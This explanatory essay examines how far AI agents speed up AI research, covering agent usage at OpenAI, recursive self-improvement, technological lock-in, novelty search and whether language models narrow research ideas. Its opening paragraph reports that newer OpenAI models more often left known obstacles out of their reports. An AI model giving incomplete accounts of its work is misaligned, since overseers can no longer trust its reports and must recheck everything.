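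This is slightly too pessimistic because a half-finished attempt is often useful, but it is too optimistic if people miss failures or have to search hard for them. In documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that its latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This tends to raise *c*, since a researcher who can't trust a model's report has to check its work. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the company's strongest research tool may also need closer checking than the one before.

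Amdahl's law may also understate the overall speed-up because it treats the work as a fixed list of tasks done one after another, while a laboratory can reorganise itself around agents. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. Supervising sixteen agents changes a researcher's job, whereas waiting for one brings little gain if the rest of the day stays the same. People are still learning to work this way. In September Fortune (2026) reported that a few OpenAI researchers seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly.

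Faster experiments can also reduce the share of the work that needs human judgement. Agents have cut the time OpenAI's researchers need to test some experimental tools from several days to one day. In August, they ran more experiments each than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also gained much more computing power over that period.

Computing, however, limits how much agents can speed up research, because an agent can write an experiment in minutes but can't make the training run much shorter. OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as agents remove others. Its experience in August suggests that researchers already have more experiments than chips to run them on. After new security rules took effect, the computing used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but teams moved to other models so quickly that they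 offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people would produce as much as a full team without agents, so agents would multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same calculation for computing power gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

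The real multipliers implied by these answers are probably lower, because a team that loses 40 per cent of its members usually loses less than 40 per cent of its output. People are also poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Still, a gain of somewhat less than double is consistent with Anthropic's third figure and far below the growth in agent use.

### Does the acceleration feed itself?

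In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the automation of AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two camps. Some think that fully automated research is on its way and could lead to rapid acceleration, while others see research agents as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both camps could accept a 1.5x or even 2x speed-up, because they disagree mainly about what it would lead to.

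A simple calculation shows what would have to happen for progress to sustain itself. Suppose that one unit of improvement in models speeds up research enough to produce *f* further units that wouldn't otherwise have come. These produce *f*² more, and so on. If *f* is below 1, the total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1/(1 − *f*).

Feedback makes the total improvement about 1.4 times as large if *f* = 0.3, and twice as large if *f* = 0.5. If *f* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so progress could continue without more staff or chips. In reality, *f* would rise as agents took over more of the work and fall as the easier ideas ran out.

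Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he means only that AI speeds up the development of its successors, he is almost certainly right, because it does so whenever *f* is above zero. His call to slow the industry makes more sense if *f* is rising quickly towards 1.

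Naam thinks that people who expect this rely too much on benchmarks. METR measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, the limit on METR's tasks had reached four hours by early 2026. For real work inside AI companies, Naam estimates that the limit is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his upward adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

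His comparison is a good reason not to convert benchmark scores directly into research ability. He acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A four-hour benchmark task might therefore take such an expert at OpenAI half an hour.

The choice of 80 per cent also affects the trend. In October OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had completed 23 per cent of tasks half as long, so at these lower success rates the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Both trends can be real if agents are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks but still fail at a fair number of short ones. An organisation that has to check everything anyway may still find it worth delegating a long task that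 succeeds one time in three. But slow progress in reliability would keep people involved in the work and keep *f* low.

A more direct test is whether models are improving faster than before. OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's similar index for the whole frontier has risen by 14 a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is at most 17 per cent higher, and the difference could be an artefact, because the indices combine different tests and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own version. Over the same period, agents' working time at OpenAI increased elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, progress should have sped up far more. Most of the increase in agents' working time is recent, though, and its effects may appear only in later models.

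Progress in Anthropic's models has accelerated more. Naam reports METR's estimate that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR, which had access to internal data, judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. This is the best evidence for Amodei's view, partly because the assessment comes from outside the company.

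Spending is another possible explanation for the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, which is usually easier than advancing it.

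The two explanations are hard to separate because more computing power lets a company both train larger models and run more agents. Estimating *f* requires knowing how fast Anthropic's models would have improved with the same chips and no agents. Some of the evidence METR used may be relevant, but Naam says Anthropic required METR to redact the most compelling parts of it.

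## Do small improvements to a technology lead to the next breakthrough?

Small improvements can lead to a breakthrough if they produce parts that a different technology can use. They can also steer developers away from one, if reaching it first requires changes that make the technology worse and developers keep only changes that help immediately. This matters for AI because agents have so far sped up small improvements much more than new ideas. The main arguments predate today's language models and come from philosophy, economics and computer simulations of evolution.

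### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that its optimists kept committing the first-step fallacy, a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. They would get a program to do something impressive and describe it as a first step towards machine intelligence, as if more steps of the same kind would get there. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus objects that this assumes the last step will succeed, which is what is in doubt, just as a person climbing a hill gets higher but has no reason to expect to reach the sky.

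The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the point in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), describing the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on one task brings the field closer to its goal. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, which people had all called steps towards something much bigger. She also repeats a joke by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Both Dreyfus and Mitchell thought the continuum left out common sense.

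A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, and Mitchell's examples have turned out differently from each other. Today's language models use little of Deep Blue, but GPT-3 belongs to the same line of models as GPT-6 Astra, which has proved conjectures that had been open for decades. People called both Deep Blue and GPT-3 first steps at the time, so that description isn't evidence either way. We need some account of when improving a technology leads to the next breakthrough.

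### Two ways to search a maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a simulation in which small improvements stop leading to progress. A simulated robot, steered by a neural network, has to find its way through a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the walls, and four more show roughly where the exit is. An evolutionary algorithm tries many networks, copies the ones with the best scores, makes small random changes to the copies and repeats. It starts with very simple networks and gradually adds connections.

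Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring a robot. In the objective search, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In novelty search, it scored higher the further it finished from places where other robots had ended up:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*,

where the *d*s are the squared distances to the *k* nearest of those places. If *k* is 3 and the nearest ones are 1, 2 and 2 units away, the novelty is (1 + 4 + 4)/3, or 3. The exit plays no part in this score. The program only checks whether a robot has happened to reach it.

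As a control, some runs selected networks at random. The table shows how many runs found a way through.

| Search | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

The direct search fails on the hard maze because a dead end runs close to the exit, while the correct route first leads away from it. Suppose one robot finishes in the dead end, 10 units from the exit, and another finishes partway along the correct route, 40 units away. The algorithm copies the first robot and discards the second, even though only the second was on its way out. Novelty search soon fills the dead end with robots. After that, a robot scores almost nothing for finishing there and more for going elsewhere.

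Novelty search also makes small changes to the networks. It differs from the other search only in which changes it keeps, so the experiment isn't evidence against small steps themselves. The problem is keeping only the changes that help immediately, which is what defines an incremental path.

In a variation on the experiment, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so novelty search treated two robots in opposite corners as identical if they were equally far from the exit. The search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Ranking methods by a single leaderboard score has the same defect, since two methods with equal scores may be very different starting points for further work.

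Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty alone needn't get lost in a large space, even though there are endless ways to be new and most are useless, because the task limits what can happen. A robot can't walk through walls, and thousands of different networks steer it into the same corner, which counts as one behaviour. The search also tries simple behaviours before complicated ones, because the networks start simple. It still worked when they described each robot by 200 points along its path, which allows vastly more behaviours than the finishing point alone.

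But Lehman and Stanley's own test in a maze without outer walls supports the objection. Robots could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes, and novelty search's success rate fell from 39 of 40 to 5 of 100. Lehman and Stanley point out that direct search did no better, which is a fair defence of novelty search, but neither method solved the maze reliably. They suggest adding minimum requirements that every candidate must meet, or using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it.

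The mazes also contained traps by design, so we can't use the results to estimate how common such traps are in real research. On the medium maze, the direct search always succeeded, though it needed about three times as many trials as novelty search. In a second experiment, on teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, the direct search still made progress, reaching an average of 2.9 metres compared with 4.0 for novelty search.

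### How a technology gets locked in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) showed how a whole market can get stuck with a technology even if everyone in it chooses sensibly.

In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each earlier adopter adds *r* to a technology's payoff, because a technology that more people use tends to improve faster. Someone who prefers A by a margin *d* compares

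*d* + *r* × (number of A adopters) with *r* × (number of B adopters),

and switches to B once B leads by more than *d*/*r* adopters.

If *d* = 2 and *r* = 0.1, the critical lead is 20. While the lead is smaller than that, people follow their own preferences, and the lead drifts by chance. Once B is more than 20 ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, which widens the lead further, so nobody chooses A again. The same applies if A is ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this drift as a random walk that must eventually reach one of these two points of no return. A technology that gets ten adopters ahead by luck has about a three in four chance of taking the whole market.

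A technology that is worse in the long run can win even without luck. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the article, considers people who all have the same preferences. Suppose A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 9 and gains 0.3. The first person is better off choosing A, which makes A slightly better, so the next person is better off choosing it too. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 39 if they had all chosen it instead.

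Arthur's historical examples include the typewriter. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys as QWERTY to stop the metal typing bars from jamming, and typists and manufacturers kept the layout after the reason for it had gone. Petrol cars are a more debatable case. Arthur thinks they gained a decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898 because of a few temporarily better designs, and he cites a 1970 engineering study which concluded that steam cars need not be heavier or more expensive to fuel than petrol cars. Other economists have disputed several such claims that the inferior technology won. These claims are hard to prove because the losing technology never got the same development.

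The model leaves out an important way to escape lock-in. Nobody in it owns a technology, so nobody has a reason to invest in B at a loss. In the example with identical people, an investor who arrives after the first 100 adopters would have to pay the next person 11 to choose B, then 10.7, then 10.4, and so on. Once the investor had paid 37 people a total of just over 200, B would be the better choice even without a payment. A small subsidy would achieve nothing, as Arthur says, but a patient investor could break the lock-in and might make a large profit.

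Lock-in also requires the leading technology to keep improving as more people use it. If those gains run out, Arthur finds that the two technologies can share the market. Lock-in is therefore strongest while small improvements are still working well, which is also when few people see a reason to try alternatives.

### Invention by combination

Arthur later gave an account of invention in which small steps matter much more. On this view, inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, and each new technology can become a component of others. An eleventh component can be paired with ten others, and a hundredth with 99, so every improvement that yields a usable component increases the number of things people could invent next.

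Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, and the Transformer both fit this account. Attention, the most important part of the Transformer, first came into use as an addition to the older language networks that the Transformer replaced.

Lock-in and invention by combination are compatible. A market may be stuck with one complete technology while work on it keeps producing parts for others. The parts help only if they fit another technology. For example, an electric car can use a better tyre developed for petrol cars, but not a better spark plug.

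But once the parts exist, someone still has to find the combination that works. Twenty components have more than a million subsets, and nearly all of them are worthless. This is the same difficulty as in the maze without outer walls.

### Submarine reactors and power stations

In nuclear power, incremental improvements led quickly to a new industry, but possibly one built on the wrong reactor design. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early to drive submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When a market for civilian power stations appeared, light water had a long head start, and by the time rival designs were ready, it was too well established to displace.

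Few people would have predicted this from the merits of the designs. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. According to Cowan, light water had a reputation as the inferior technology.

Submarine reactors gave power stations a working design and years of experience. Without them, nuclear power stations would probably have taken longer to develop. They also held back gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors by making it unattractive to spend the same effort on those designs. How much the world lost is uncertain, since the rival designs may have looked better partly because engineers had less experience of their faults. The Navy was also choosing a submarine engine, so it didn't judge designs by what mattered to an electricity company.

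### Graphics chips and deep learning

The chips that now train language models began as graphics processors, which manufacturers improved year after year to make video games look better. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and training a neural network needs similar arithmetic. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) identifies AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on graphics processors, as the tipping point for deep learning.

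*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that arrives before suitable hardware and software can wrongly look like a failure. Neural networks, including the one from 1989 that Karpathy rebuilt, were in that position for a long time because the data and training they needed were hardly affordable.

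Graphics chips contributed enormously, but this would have been almost impossible to plan. A government that wanted intelligent machines in 1995 would not have funded better video games. Ordinary processors had also improved steadily, but they were better suited to methods that perform one operation at a time. A researcher who judged ideas by how well they ran on those processors would have had good reason to give up on large neural networks.

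Hooker expects the problem to get worse as manufacturers build chips for particular kinds of AI, which makes it more expensive to depart from the usual methods. *Beyond Moore's Law* gives text diffusion as an example of an idea that could be held back. A diffusion model produces a rough version of a whole passage and refines it over several rounds, whereas a standard language model writes one token at a time. Nobody knows whether diffusion would be better than the standard approach on chips designed for it, and a fair comparison gets more expensive each year that manufacturers design chips around Transformers.

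### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

If progress in AI consisted of many small improvements, the danger of missing a breakthrough would matter less. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000, which seemed to fit that pattern.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the best-known algorithmic improvements of the period to find out which were responsible for the progress. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. Small improvements evidently overlap, so one can't simply multiply the gains claimed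 in the papers that introduced them.

The missing gains seem to come from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, at several sizes. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^(−*α*) for an old method and *C*^(−*β*) for a new one, where *C* is the amount of computing. The computing saved by the new method then grows in proportion to

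*C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If they are 0.08 and 0.10 (invented figures), the saving grows as *C*^0.2, or tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in the computing budget.

In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide computing between model size and training text, contributes a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain that the study could account for.

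Only the Transformer counts as a breakthrough here. Chinchilla corrected a rule that earlier researchers had gotten wrong, partly because their models were too small. Small experiments can therefore mislead a whole field for a while, even when researchers measure carefully.

The factor of 352 is rather uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate is extrapolated to budgets many thousands of times larger than those tested. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings might have helped the LSTMs, since hardly anyone has studied how to scale them, while researchers have spent years tuning Transformers. Some of the measured gap could therefore be due to lock-in, with the Transformer looking better because so many people have worked on it.

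Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han place the emphasis differently in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They combined a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of training text from each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Collecting and filtering text is very incremental research. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test many such changes simply by training on different data and comparing the results.

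The two studies hardly contradict each other. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han measured what happened after that breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that data quality and a few methods that work better at scale might explain much of the measured gain, and that earlier research mostly overlooked them.

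Patel and Han also give the best reason not to dismiss the small changes to models. As models grow, training becomes unstable, runs out of memory and becomes impractically slow. Many modest inventions of the past few years removed these obstacles. They barely improve a small model, but without them nobody could have trained a large one, and the Transformer's advantage at large scale would have stayed theoretical.

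This also affects how to interpret contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where inventions made up only about a seventh of the progress. The score comes from one small model, so it doesn't measure benefits that appear only in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but large ones better, and such a contest would reject those methods.

### When small steps lead onward

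For small improvements to lead to a breakthrough, the parts have to be reusable. Graphics chips were reusable because they could do arithmetic for any purpose, and attention was reusable because it worked without the network it was originally part of. Gains that depend on everything else staying the same, such as the ideal learning rate for one model, usually don't carry over. Developers can check for this with fairly little effort by moving an improvement into a different system and seeing whether it still helps.

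Exploring other routes also has to be cheap. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, which is easy to run with a simulated robot but infeasible with a frontier model. If an unpopular method needs ten rounds of improvement before it overtakes the standard one, a hobbyist can pay for them at $100 a round. At $10 million a round, the method needs an investor who is willing to lose money for a while. Agents could lower the cost of the programming, but not of the chips.

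Finally, the measure of success has to reward intermediate steps as well as the best result so far. In AI, one such measure is how fast a method improves with scale. Suppose each doubling of computing power cuts the standard method's reducible loss by 5 per cent. A new method starts with a loss 10 per cent higher, but each doubling cuts it by 7 per cent. The new method looks worse if it is tested only at the starting size, but tests at several sizes would show it catching up, and it should overtake the standard method after five doublings. A laboratory that ranked ideas by their trend might have recognised the Transformer's advantage from small models, provided the trend held. But no such measure would have identified video games as a route to better neural networks, because nobody was yet comparing the two.

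## Will language models lead AI research to its next breakthrough or away from it?

Nobody has shown whether better language models will themselves produce the next breakthrough, and some leading experts disagree. If the breakthrough requires another approach, today's models can help people find it by making experiments cheaper. But when models choose the ideas, they tend to stay close to what researchers already study.

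Whether language models are the right design for general intelligence is a separate question from how using them as researchers affects the field. They could be a dead end as a design and still write the code for the one that replaces them. They could also be the right design even if relying on them as researchers made the field less varied.

### The case that language models are a detour

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left and founded AMI Labs. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand, predict and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He pointed out that AI can prove theorems, while robots still struggle with housework that a ten-year-old can do without training.

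His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how the world will change after an action. AMI Labs is building one with a design called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder, *E*, turns a scene *x* into a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor, *P*, takes this description and an action *a*, and estimates the description of the later scene *y*. Training reduces the error

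‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖².

If a robot pushes a cup across a garden table, a model that predicts every pixel has to predict how the leaves in the background move, whereas the encoder can leave them out and keep the position of the cup. The robot can then run several possible actions through the predictor and choose the one with the best predicted result. Training needs a safeguard to stop the encoder from describing every scene with the same numbers, which would eliminate the prediction error but make the encoder useless.

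Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a newsletter article from July 2026, reports that a robot using Meta's version of this design moved objects it had never seen before, though planning with such models has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks. This is promising for robotics, but it is little evidence that the design would be better than language models at mathematics or AI research.

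LeCun also argues that a four-year-old has received more raw data through sight and touch than a typical language model receives in training, as Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* recounts. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, and LeCun's own design discards most sensory detail.

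His view of language models has softened in one respect. While he was still at Meta, in the interview that Xataka quotes, he described a language model as a system with a gigantic memory that doesn't invent new solutions. By October 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he was saying that current AI only replays human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is a large one here because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software.

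Yann LeCun has been less consistent about whether language models could lead to human-level intelligence. In June he said that building better ones could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In September he told students in Paris that they were not a viable path (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026)). He has a financial interest in the question, because investors have put $1.03 billion into his startup, AMI Labs.

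Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to how language models learn. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described an algorithm called temporal difference learning, which revises a prediction as soon as a better one is available. If *V*(*s*) is the reward a learner expects from its present situation, and it then receives a reward *r* and reaches a new situation *s*′, the algorithm changes *V*(*s*) by

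α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)],

where α is the learning rate and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A chess player who expected to win but finds after one move that the position is bad can learn from this immediately, without waiting to lose.

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. His criticism applies best to pre-training, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets a model learn from the consequences of its own attempts. But this learning normally stops before release. An agent can write itself notes about a failed experiment, but the experiment doesn't change the model's parameters.

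Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks language models learn too little from each example. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", he says in Patel (2025), *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, followed by another age of research, "just with big computers". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expected models a hundred times larger to make a difference but not to transform everything.

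Sutskever thinks models lack something related to research judgement. He suggests that emotions may act as a value function in people, a running estimate of how well things are going (The Decoder (2025)). A researcher with a good value function would drop a bad approach long before the final result. The agents in the shadow evaluations, which tried to answer the questions of unpublished papers, were poor at this. But Sutskever gave the interview in November 2025, before most of the results that make agents look capable of research, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. He also declined to describe his own technical ideas, so readers cannot judge whether they are better.

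### Did the boom in language models delay other approaches?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, made a different complaint in 2024. He said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention away from other approaches. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark this October, but Chollet's views have become more complicated since he made it.

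In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test, where GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. In a post that Willison quotes, Chollet wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that was "never seen before in the GPT-family models". Chollet had earlier accused OpenAI of delaying progress, but he recognised this as an advance, and OpenAI had made it with a language model.

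In his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* the following year, Chollet (2025) still argued that large-scale pre-training had stopped improving true generalisation. The two statements are compatible if he objects to making models larger, and not to language models as such. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he also expects the field to move towards systems that adapt to new problems. When he launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, he again meant it to expose the limits of current models in novel situations, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the benchmark six months later.

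Chollet's estimate of five to ten years is a guess that is nearly impossible to test, because it depends on what other researchers would have achieved with the same money. The boom also paid for chips, software and training that people working on other approaches can use. His concern is still reasonable, since money does go to a leading technology even if it is not the best one in the long run, as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

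### OpenAI's case for staying on the path

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the most confident answer to the sceptics in April 2026. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, he said that he considered the debate about how far text models could go to be settled, and that they would reach general intelligence (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). His main evidence was that a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. This shows that the model could do valuable work in physics, but leaves open whether the same approach will lead to general intelligence.

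Brockman's explanation of OpenAI's strategy is more useful than his forecast. The company had closed its video generator, Sora, although the technology was making progress. Sora's models belong to a different branch of technology from the GPT series, and OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to develop both for its products. It continued Sora's research for robotics and kept ChatGPT's image generation, which runs on the GPT architecture. A method outside the main technology is harder to justify because it can't share that technology's chips, code and staff, so it has to be worth the entire expense by itself.

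Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. Brockman replied "absolutely, yes", but said a company has to make a bet. He compared this to adding arrows, which cancel out if they point in random directions and add up if they point the same way.

The comparison suits a company that knows where it is going. One hundred arrows of length one add up to a distance of 100 if they all point the same way, but typically to only about 10 if their directions are random. When the destination is unknown, efforts don't need to add up this way, because if 100 teams set out in different directions and one finds a better method, the other 99 can follow it. Brockman himself said that almost any mathematically sound idea now gives fairly good results, which suggests many directions are worth trying.

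Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He argues that a new technique such as reasoning leaves a lot of room for quick gains in computing, data and efficiency, and points to the progress from o1-preview to o3, which took about half a year. But we would also expect rapid early gains from a technique that later levelled off.

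Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). He observes that important ones tend to come from people with access to a lot of computing power. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models start as ordinary pre-trained models, so the new method built on the old one.

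Reasoning training was a breakthrough that came from incremental work on language models. This is good evidence that such work can lead to more than slightly better language models.

The link between computing power and new algorithms has at least two explanations. Some methods, like the Transformer, show their full advantage only at large scale, so researchers with small budgets can't see how good they are. Laboratories with the most chips also hire many of the best researchers, who might have had good ideas anywhere. If the second explanation is right, giving a rival approach more chips would not by itself produce new algorithms.

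Pachocki's claim is also hard to refute, because "scaling" doesn't commit him to any particular design. He notes that OpenAI's forerunner of the GPT models came from scaling up recurrent networks, the kind that Transformers replaced. If a JEPA system trained on an enormous computer became the best AI in 2030, Pachocki could call it another discovery along the path of scaling, and LeCun could say he had been right. A clearer test is whether the next big advance starts from a pre-trained language model.

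The two sides also set different standards. LeCun wants an intelligence that learns about the physical world as people do. Pachocki thinks an AI only has to surpass people in enough areas to become very useful or very dangerous. LeCun could therefore be right about housework without showing anything about research that people do on computers.

### How models might narrow the search

If language models are not the route to the next breakthrough, their usefulness as researchers depends partly on which ideas they try. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested how varied those ideas are in *The Alien Space of Science*. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring concepts, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating models. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose combinations of three concepts that would make new and feasible research projects.

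Each model did this 300 times, starting afresh each time. Artiles and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. For example, 50 completely different ideas, each repeated six times, would score 50. Claude's 300 ideas scored 56.5 and Gemini's 97.4, while random combinations scored 250.4. Both models repeatedly proposed ideas about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

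Much of this apparent narrowness comes from starting afresh for each idea. When Claude produced all 300 ideas in one session and could see its earlier ones, its score rose to 197.9. A person who forgot each suggestion before making the next would probably repeat themselves too, and the study has no human group for comparison. A laboratory could get much of the variety it wants from its agents by showing them what other agents have already proposed.

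The loss of variety during experiments may be harder to prevent. Artiles and colleagues put ten ideas from each source through an automated research program, which refined them, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten initial ideas were about interpretability, but eight of the ten final reports were. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking only the initial proposals for variety wouldn't be enough.

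Research can also narrow toward what agents can measure. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure. The same applies to the work agents choose, since a laboratory that rewards agents for their scores will get more quick, small gains and fewer designs that need a year of development.

Laboratories that use similar models may also end up with similar ideas. Artiles and colleagues had Claude and Gemini combine concepts into ideas, starting afresh for each one. Of all the pairs of concepts that either model combined, 11.6 per cent appeared in both models' lists. By comparison, the overlap between random combinations and those from a sampler designed to avoid familiar ideas was only 1.3 per cent. Competing laboratories have traditionally provided some protection against one group's blind spots, but they provide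 less if their agents share those blind spots.

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models' ideas match upcoming research. Models received recent literature on 52 machine learning topics and proposed five ideas each time. When GPT-4.1 was given a summary of recent work, at least one of its ideas matched a paper from the next three or four months in 76 per cent of cases. A model that proposes an idea researchers are about to have anyway saves them some time but doesn't change the field's direction.

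The figure should be read with some caution because a vague idea matches many papers. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 95 per cent. Li and colleagues found that its proposals were broader, but could not tell how much of its advantage came from that breadth. Some models may also have been trained on the later papers.

### Evidence from 41 million papers

In the largest study of whether AI narrows research, Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively, and with 22 per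 cent less engagement between scientists.

Much of the AI in these papers is not generative. The study covers several eras of AI, including older programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements. These programs need a lot of data, so they draw researchers to questions for which data already exist. Language models that suggest hypotheses or write code might have a different effect, in either direction.

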